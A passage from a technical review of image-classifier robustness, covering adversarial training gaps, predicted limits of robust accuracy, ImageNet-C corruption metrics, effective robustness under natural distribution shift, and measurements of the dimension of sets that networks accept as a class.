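| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points seems to contain a mistake. For the MeanSparse network, Bunzel reports an accuracy of 75.13% and a loss of 20.21 points, which implies that the matching ordinary network has an accuracy of 95.34%. WideResNet-40-8 has that accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is therefore a better estimate.

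These averages also include many old networks, so they overstate the gap for the best recent ones. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 93.68%. That is 1.1 to 2.3 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which has 94.78% in RobustBench and 96.0% in Bunzel's sources, and 5.8 points below the best ordinary network, which has 99.5%.

The smaller estimate is probably too low, because the robust network is much larger and was trained on 300 million more images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that extra images helped an ordinary network too. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require training the same architecture on the same images with and without attacks. Bunzel recommends training ordinary versions of the missing architectures, which would control for architecture but not for training images.

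### A predicted limit of about 90% robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more data could close the rest of the gap on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For perfect synthetic images, the main formula is

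$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters on the right are constants that they estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E remains however large both become. Two versions of the fit put E at 0.48 and 0.52, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Robust error would therefore never fall much below 10%, even with unlimited computation.

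Within the range of the experiments, the formulas correctly predicted losses for two image generators that the researchers had left out of the fit. They also implied that the previous best network, which had 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same training computation, compared with 70.69% for the earlier one. A larger budget then produced the leading score of 73.71%.

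Further progress by this route seems to require vastly more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors used to train large AI models in 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, since a small error in an exponent can change the required computation enormously. The limit of 90% also applies only to scaling up one training method with one type of network, so it doesn't rule out a better method with a lower robust error. The ranking doesn't yet include a result that tests the prediction, because the 2024 network was still in first place in April 2026.

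### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

The test itself could also limit robust accuracy, because some attacks may change an image's true label. To find out how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions.

On average, the people classified about 64% of these images correctly. If they also classified correctly every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted limit for networks, but the match may be partly a coincidence. The people were only about 25 points more accurate on the unperturbed versions of the 2,629 images, so perhaps a third of their mistakes had nothing to do with the attack.

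Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the network's errors and 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the network's label rather than the original, so the network was arguably correct about the attacked image. The rest mostly showed no clear object.

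Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Deleting these images may overstate the network's robustness, because an attacker who had to preserve the true label might find another perturbation that still fools it. On all 10,000 images, robust error against such an attacker would be between 19.0%, if no valid perturbation worked on any of the 727 invalid images, and 26.3%, if one worked on each. The error gap would be between 12.7 and 20.0 points. Judging by AutoAttack and this small study, changed labels therefore account for at most about 7 points of the gap.

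This finding qualifies the earlier assumption that a change of 8/255 almost never alters the true label on CIFAR-10. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with a pattern that means nothing to a person, but fooling a very robust network more often requires making the image look like another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do. As networks improve, a growing share of their measured robust error could therefore come from the test, which counts an error even when the attack has changed the true label.

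All three of the study's participants belonged to the research team, and small CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise even without an attack. With so few participants, the count of 727 could easily change by a hundred or more. Establishing how much of the measured error is invalid would take many more participants and attacks on several networks.

### Safe and unsafe directions

Shrinking the radius to exclude perturbations that change the true label would also exclude harmless ones that a classifier ought to withstand. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues argue that the problem is using the same limit in every direction. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and safe otherwise. In one example, they separately applied Gaussian noise, motion blur and stronger colours to a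 photograph of rose hips. Each change had an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255, and the fruit remained recognisable. Another change of the same norm produced an image of a different class.

They measure the threat of a perturbation δ by how far it goes in the unsafe directions:

$$\text{threat}(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\frac{\max(0,\;\delta\cdot u)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here u is an unsafe direction of length 1, and g(x, u) is how far the image x can move in that direction before its true label changes. A perturbation with a threat below 1 therefore can't change the true label. Nobody knows these distances for photographs, so Muthukumar and colleagues use the directions from each image towards 50 training images of every other class, and set g to half the distance between the two images.

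Suppose the nearest of those training images is 100 away from an ImageNet photograph, so g is at least 50. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 39, but its largest component along any of 50,000 directions is only about 0.5, so its threat is about 0.01. A perturbation of length 39 that goes straight towards the training image has a threat of 0.78. Any ℓ2 limit that allows the noise also allows this perturbation, which takes the photograph most of the way to a possible change of label.

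Muthukumar and colleagues compared the measures on 5,000 ImageNet images with 30 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. Many corruptions that preserve the label had ℓ∞ norms as large as the difference between two images of different classes, so no ℓ∞ limit could separate the two groups. A threshold on the threat allowed most corruptions and excluded the class changes. Severe weather and digital effects often had a high threat, which seems reasonable because they can hide much of the object.

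They also attacked robust ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, four times the usual radius, and then reduced each perturbation until its threat was low enough. The robust accuracy of the best network, a ConvNeXt-L, rose from 25% to 32%, and that of XCiT-L12 rose from 4% to 17%.

These increases do not measure the share of errors caused by changed labels. Muthukumar and colleagues say they also used 16/255, or 0.063, as the limit on the threat, although the true label is at risk only when the threat is near 1. This limit excludes any perturbation that moves an image more than about 3% of the way towards one of the chosen training images, and many of the excluded perturbations must be harmless. They also reduced the perturbations after the attack had finished, and an attack that respected the limit from the start would probably find more errors. The count of 727 CIFAR-10 images is better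 evidence of how much of the gap comes from changed labels, because people looked at the pictures.

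## Corrupted and newly collected ImageNet test sets

Most changes to images in practice, such as those caused by fog, a dirty lens or a cheap camera, don't depend on the classifier. Two families of ImageNet test sets measure the shifted error that such changes cause. One applies artificial corruptions to existing test images, and the other consists of newly collected photographs. Networks with low robust error do better than ordinary ones on some of these test sets and worse on others.

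### The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test images:

| Group | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot (from the discrete nature of light), impulse (coloured specks, as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
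| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Some corruptions also vary from image to image. For example, each foggy image has its own fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how networks perform under changes that weren't in their training data. They supply four others for development, such as speckle noise and spattered mud.

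Corrupted images in ImageNet-C keep their original labels, which is questionable at severity 5, the highest level. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out that level because the corruption often obscures the object. Even a perfect classifier would therefore probably misclassify some images in ImageNet-C.

### Computing the mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Let E(c, s) be a network's error on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error, or CE, is

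$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E(c,s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}(c,s)}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs, written as a percentage. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, so an mCE is not an error rate, although papers often print it with a percent sign.

The relative CE compares how much error the corruption adds. It subtracts each network's standard error first:

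$$\text{relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E(c,s)-E_{\text{standard}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}(c,s)-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{standard}}\big)}$$

ResNet-50 has a standard error of 23.9%, and AlexNet has one of 43.5%. The appendix to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* lists AlexNet's error on each corruption, and multiplying by the published CEs gives ResNet-50's:

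| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | CE | Relative CE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% | 80 | 104 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 61.5% | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54.1% | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.2% | 57 | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 46.7% | 77 | 132 |

For fog, the CE is 54.1/81.9, or 66%. The relative CE is (54.1 − 23.9)/(81.9 − 43.5), or 79%. The five corruptions in the table have an average CE of 71 and an average relative CE of 95. Over all 15, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0.

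ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on every corruption, but its error rises slightly more when images are corrupted. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, AlexNet's error rises by 35 points, from 43.5% to 78.9%, and ResNet-50's by 37, from 23.9% to 61.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress on corrupted images between the two networks came from better standard accuracy. That wasn't true of every newer network, since ResNeXt-101, a larger network related to ResNet-50, had a relative mCE of 80.1.

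The same disagreement appears in recent work on models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests these models with 49 types of corruption and ranks them by mCE and by the accuracy they lose relative to how much the image helps them. The Qwen models tend to have a low mCE because they are accurate to begin with, while InternVL3.5 has a higher mCE but does better on the relative measure.

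### ImageNet-C scores from 2019 to 2026

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *AugMix* that the error of modern networks rose from 22% on ImageNet to 64% on ImageNet-C. The 64% may be a mean corruption error (mCE) rather than an average error. ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101 had standard errors of 22.9% and 21.0%, and their mCEs of 68.2 and 62.2 correspond to average errors of about 54% and 49%. Either way, corruption more than doubled the error of the best networks at the time.

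Current networks do far better on corrupted images. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network trained on a very large image collection without labels or captions. With a linear classifier trained on top, the network has a standard error of 11.6% and an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, where lower is better. The average error on corrupted images is about 15% if that score is an mCE, or 19.6% if it is a plain average. Corruption therefore adds between 4 and 8 points to the error, compared with 37 for ResNet-50.

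Noise and blur still reduce the accuracy of some networks. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy falls visibly starting at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Tu and colleagues, who tested 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions and found that a model's sensitivity to blur depended strongly on its image encoder's architecture.

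The meaning of the better scores is less clear. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most of these corruptions are no longer new to networks trained on images from the web, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They easily found examples in LAION, a large public collection of captioned images. Fog is hardly a distribution shift for a network that has seen thousands of foggy photographs, so the network may classify foggy images well without being any better at handling unfamiliar changes.

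They therefore built a new test set, LAION-C, from six deliberately strange distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C about 40, on a standard measure of distance between image collections based on CLIP's features. The scores of 58 networks had levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes but still differed widely on LAION-C.

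The low accuracies on LAION-C are weaker evidence that its images are unfamiliar, because Li and colleagues chose the highest distortion intensities so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. In a more informative comparison, nineteen people classified the distorted images in a laboratory, and the best networks matched or beat the best participants. Exposure to ordinary fog and noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of the progress since 2019.

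### Adversarial training on corrupted CIFAR-10 images

Ford and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps with corruptions that no attacker chose. The table gives some of the accuracies of their CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise, σ up to 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
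| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

(The average leaves out Gaussian noise, since one of the networks had trained on it.)

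Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on noise, pixelation and glass blur. It helped less consistently with other blurs and slightly reduced accuracy on defocus blur. It greatly reduced accuracy on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, the ordinary network had 85.7% accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 55.3%. The adversarially trained network's higher standard error explains only part of this gap, because it was 8 percentage points behind on the mildest contrast corruption.

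A possible explanation is that these networks learn to ignore faint patterns. Suppose the outline of a bird differs from the sky by 0.2 in each colour value, and the contrast is then cut to a tenth, leaving a difference of 0.02. An attacker who may change every value by up to 8/255 can erase any difference up to 0.06, so adversarial training discourages the network from using an outline that faint. Gaussian noise also obscures faint outlines, which would explain why the noise-trained network does even worse on low contrast. Ford and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

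Other training methods reduce error on corrupted images much more than adversarial training does. AugMix makes several altered versions of each training image with simple operations such as rotation, blends them with the original and penalizes the network if its predictions for the versions disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations that overlap with the test corruptions. Across four architectures on CIFAR-10-C, average error was 29.0% for ordinary training, 27.2% for adversarial training and 12.5% for AugMix. AugMix is therefore a better choice than adversarial training for someone worried about bad weather and poor cameras but not about attackers.

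### Why one radius cannot rank noise, blur and fog

Ford and colleagues found that glass blur causes far more errors than low contrast in the ordinary network, but fewer in the noise-trained network. Therefore, no single measure of corruption size, comparable to the radius ρ of a perturbation, can correctly predict for both networks which of the two corruptions causes more errors.

The Euclidean length of a corruption doesn't predict whether it will cause an error, because length ignores direction. Suppose the nearest error to an ImageNet photograph is 0.5 away, across a flat boundary. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 39 but almost never crosses the boundary, because it typically moves the image only about 0.1 toward or away from it. A smooth change of the same length, such as a layer of fog, crosses the boundary if just 1.3% of its length points toward it. If the change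 is parallel to the boundary, it doesn't cause an error. The half-space formula that links noise error to robust error requires noise that is equally strong in every direction, so it doesn't apply to fog or blur.

How much a blur changes a picture also depends on the picture. Blurring removes fine detail, so it barely changes a photograph of a clear sky but changes a photograph of gravel a lot. The five severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions, because Hendrycks and Dietterich set them separately for each one. Dividing a classifier's errors by AlexNet's makes the corruptions more comparable, but it measures their difficulty for only one old network.

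### Noise applied in memory and noise saved as JPEG

Hendrycks and Dietterich released the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues found that this compression can greatly reduce accuracy. On the most severe Gaussian noise corruption, their noise-trained Inception v3 network had 57% accuracy when they added the noise in memory, just before the network received the image, but 10% on the released files.

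People can hardly see the difference between the uncompressed and compressed versions of a noisy image. In one example, the network labelled the uncompressed version "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine" with 52% confidence.

Training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise, averaged over all five severities, from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was added in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released compressed files. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on the exact form of the noise. Compression probably matters because it discards some fine detail, so the changes to neighbouring pixels are no longer independent of each other as they were in training.

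The result is less surprising given how close noisy images are to errors. If a network mislabels 43% of the noisy copies of an image, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of them are within 0.18σ of an error. A small further change can then alter many predictions, even if nobody designed it to cause errors.

This also complicates comparisons between papers, because some researchers apply the corruptions in memory and others use the released files. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers have used slightly different processing for ImageNet-C, and reports both the plain average error and the mCE. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem, because its images were saved without compression.

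### New photographs and the linear relation

Corruptions are easy to produce but may not resemble the differences between collections of real photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including corruptions and new photographs.

One of their new test sets is ImageNetV2, which researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Another is ObjectNet, which shows household and other objects in a variety of scenes. They also used frames from two video collections. People had checked the images in these sets, and earlier work had found that people are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original. Wrong labels or images that are impossible to classify are therefore unlikely to explain a fall in a network's accuracy.

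All 78 ordinary networks in the study were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but the size of the drop was very predictable from standard accuracy. When Taori and colleagues converted accuracy on each test set to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) and plotted one against the other, the networks lay almost exactly on a straight line. Standard accuracy explained nearly 100% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet, and 95% and 83% on the two sets of video frames.

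The relation between standard accuracy and accuracy on a new test set depends on how the new images were chosen. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 do little better than guessing on it. For more accurate networks, each extra point of standard accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against standard accuracy therefore bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50.

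### Effective robustness

If standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, a network can improve on new photographs simply by being a better classifier. To find out whether a training method does more than that, Taori and colleagues measure how far a network lies above the line. Write β(a) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts at standard accuracy a. Then

$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{shifted accuracy}-\beta(\text{standard accuracy})$$

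For example, suppose that on some new test set the line multiplies a network's odds of being right by 7/12. A network with a standard accuracy of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2.33 to 1, or 70%. Two networks from Taori and colleagues' own illustration would then have these scores:

| | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
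| Network A | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| Network B | 90% | 76% | 84% | −8 points |

Network B makes slightly fewer mistakes on the new images, so it is the better choice for classifying them. Network A is more interesting for research because its training method might also help a network with higher standard accuracy.

A training method can raise a network's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both test sets. Suppose an ordinary network has a standard accuracy of 80% and a shifted accuracy of 70%, exactly on the line, and a new training method changes these to 70% and 65%. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of 58% for a network with a standard accuracy of 70%, so effective robustness is +7 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method produces, which here is −5 points. A useful method has to score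 above zero on both measures.

Very few methods in the study did better than the line predicted. On the new test sets, the clearest exceptions were some networks trained on far more images, but their gains were small. One network trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

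Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. Accuracy fell with less data, but the networks stayed on the same line. Training on more images of the same kind therefore doesn't seem to give effective robustness, at least at this scale.

### Whether the linear relation still holds

Results changed after 2020 with CLIP and similar networks. In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues studied networks made by averaging the weights of CLIP before and after further training on ImageNet. These networks lay above the line for ordinary ImageNet networks, but their effective robustness is harder to interpret because CLIP learned from web images. The original ImageNet test set is therefore also a shifted distribution for CLIP, and the line compares accuracy under two different shifts.

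Results in *DINOv3* show how the relation has fared among recent networks. All of those below have a linear classifier trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Trained with text | Standard accuracy | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEcore | yes | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | yes | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | no | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
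| EVA-CLIP | yes | 87.9% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 33.0 |
| AIMv2 | yes | 87.9% | 79.5% | 69.0% | 29.5 |
| DINOv2 | no | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 24.1 |

The last four networks have standard accuracies within about a point of each other. Their accuracies differ by up to 2 points on ImageNetV2 and by nearly 13 points on ObjectNet. Standard accuracy therefore predicts performance well on a test set collected in the same way as the original, but poorly on ObjectNet.

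Training on captions doesn't explain the differences. DINOv3 was trained without captions, but it scores at least 7 points higher on ObjectNet than two of the four networks trained with text, and it has the best ImageNet-C score in the table. The choice and quality of training images may matter more, but these networks also differ in size and training method, so the table isn't enough to tell which factor is responsible.

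Network size seems to have little effect on robustness beyond its association with standard accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of shifts whose strength varies continuously, found that larger networks lost less accuracy, but that the number of parameters no longer explained the improvement after adjustment for standard accuracy.

The linear relation between standard and shifted accuracy depends on the corruption. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks from which they had removed between 50% and 95% of the weights. Across three methods of choosing which weights to remove, standard accuracy explained 89% to 97% of the variation in accuracy on brightened images, but only 10% to 47% on images with Gaussian noise. With one method, networks that were more accurate on clean images tended to be less accurate on noisy ones. They also tried several other measures of a network's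 behaviour, and none predicted shifted accuracy best in every case.

### When robust error predicts shifted error

A low robust error guarantees a low shifted error only if the shift moves no image by more than the radius used to measure robust error. Most corruptions move images much further than the usual radii, so any broader connection between the two errors has to be established by experiment.

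Taori and colleagues calculated each network's effective robustness under small PGD attacks and on ImageNetV2, and found a correlation of −0.05 between the two. Networks that resisted attacks better than their standard accuracy predicted were therefore not noticeably more likely to do better than predicted on new photographs. The correlation was only 0.24 when they used average accuracy on corrupted images instead of accuracy under attack. Some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others, but training on them didn't give networks substantial effective robustness on the new test sets.

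Adversarial training can therefore increase error on a test set like ImageNetV2, because it raises standard error. Robust ImageNet networks lose 8.5 points of standard accuracy on average, according to Bunzel. On the line in the worked example, a loss of that size takes a network from 80% to 71.5% standard accuracy and lowers its shifted accuracy from 70% to about 59%. Unless adversarial training also raises shifted accuracy above what the line predicts, the network will have lower robust error but higher shifted error.

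Adversarially trained networks did rise above the line in tests with neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues counted a network as wrong on a frame if it mislabelled any of the similar-looking frames just before or after it. This resembles robust error because it depends on the worst of many small changes, though no attacker designed them. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. But their standard accuracy was so much lower that they still did worse overall than ordinary networks, with an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points among ResNet-50 networks.

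At least one adversarially trained network showed gains on both measures. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, it had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Perhaps adversarial training made it rely less on fine texture, which a painting or sculpture often lacks. A result from one network doesn't show that adversarial training generally helps with such images.

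A training method can also make a network more stable under ordinary image changes without protecting it from adversarial attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already defeated with stronger attacks. On short sequences in which an image gradually tilts, brightens or blurs, it made the network's prediction change between frames 41% less often. Stability under these changes may therefore be a poor guide to a network's robust error.

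Robust error predicts performance best when the shift makes many small, nearly independent changes to pixels, as noise does, or when a single failure among several almost identical images counts as an error. Even then, it can't replace a direct test, because an adversarially trained network may start with a much higher standard error. On images with fog or low contrast, a network with lower robust error can perform much worse. For new photographs collected in the same way as the old ones, standard error is the better predictor.

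## The sets of images that networks accept as a class

Most possible images look like random noise, but a classifier has to label those too, and it often does so with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. They say an ordinary network accepts so many images as cats that every photograph of a truck is close to one of them. As evidence, they report that the set of images a network accepts as a class has a very high measured dimension. However, this measurement depends heavily on where they start searching for those images.

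### Measuring the dimension of a class

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that it assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^d : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

To sample this set, they start from an image of pure noise, with each colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They change the image in small steps that raise the probability of class c, clip the values back into range, and stop when the probability passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times from fresh noise.

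They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

This equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2.

Another method estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the dimension rises. The second neighbour is typically 7% further away than the first in 10 dimensions, but only 0.14% further in 500. The method needs an enormous number of samples in high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

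| Network and input size | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour estimate, network | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP on small images, 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
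| CLIP on full-size images, 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The ResNet-50 has 76.52% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and its confidence threshold was 80%. For CLIP, the set contains images whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6, about twice the usual score for real photographs. The set for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

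Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially many images that people would reject. They call this exponential misalignment.

### How the starting noise affects the result

These sets have full dimension in the strict mathematical sense for every network, robust or not. A network's confidence changes continuously, so an image accepted with 91% confidence has a small ball of accepted images around it. The participation ratio instead describes how the samples are spread, which depends on which part of the set the search reaches.

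An ordinary network becomes confident after a very small change to the noise, so the samples are almost the same as the noise they started from. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If the changes have an average squared length of 1 and are unrelated to the starting noise, the samples' ratio can't fall below about 2,900, whatever the shape of the set.

The number of samples matters too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a finite sample lowers the measured ratio. When every pixel is observed, their approximation becomes

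$$\frac{1}{\text{measured ratio}}\approx\frac{1}{\text{number of samples}}+\frac{1}{\text{true ratio}}$$

A million images of pure noise would therefore give a measured ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, nearly the same as the figures for the two ordinary networks. Salvatore and colleagues also found that samples from ordinary networks had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a similar problem in measurements of transformers, where noise equally strong in every direction raises the participation ratio towards its maximum.

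If the search started from photographs of trucks instead, an ordinary network would accept them as cats after tiny changes. The samples would still look like trucks, and their participation ratio would be close to that of truck photographs, about 10. The set of images accepted as cats could therefore appear to have 10 dimensions or 3,060, depending on the starting images.

The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people recognise many images that aren't ordinary photographs. For example, if the colour values in a set of cat photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a participation ratio of 10, blending the photographs half and half with uniform noise raises the ratio to about 54. People could probably still recognise many of the blends. A ratio of 54 is far below 3,060, so a real difference between people and ordinary networks remains. But the measurement mostly shows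 that an ordinary network will accept almost any noise image as a cat after a small change.

### The ellipsoid model

To explain why a higher dimension would bring the set closer to every image, Salvatore and colleagues replace it with an ellipsoid. It extends in k of the d directions and is completely flat in the rest. Its centre and the image are both random points in the cube of possible images, so they differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each direction. The ellipsoid can make up the difference in the k directions where it extends, but not in the other d − k. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is approximately

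$$\frac{d-k}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\frac{k}{6}}-R\right\}^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

Salvatore and colleagues use d = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. The formula gives a squared distance of about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 262 for a 1,500-dimensional one. At full dimension it gives 11, while they report about 50. The formula's result is too low there because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, ignoring the short radii.

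Even at full dimension, the model doesn't put images close enough to the set to explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is about four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

The distance also depends on the size of the ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues chose the radii to match the volume they estimated for an ordinary network's set. If every radius were 0.1, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would be at a squared distance of 507, nearly as far away as a single random point.

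Linear classifiers show that a high measured dimension doesn't imply a high robust error. Raising a linear classifier's score moves the noise only along its weight vector w. Apart from the effect of clipping, the samples therefore lose variance in at most one direction, and the participation ratio stays close to d whatever the weights are. Yet in the Gaussian example with 150,528 dimensions, two of the linear classifiers had robust errors of 1.0% and 94%.

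### The test on 18 networks

If high dimension causes adversarial examples, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio averaged over the ten classes fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the neighbour estimate fell to about 150. They call the correlation clear and plot it, but don't give a coefficient. ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

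They also looked at the samples themselves:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio for some classes | Appearance of the samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | noise |
| 43.21% | dog 1,397, frog 3,016 | unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | horse 289, dog 307 | recognisable for these classes |
| 71.07% | deer 80, dog 133, horse 140 | recognisable for these classes |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the measurement reflects something about how networks process images. Starting from noise, the search produced images of recognisable animals, but only for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

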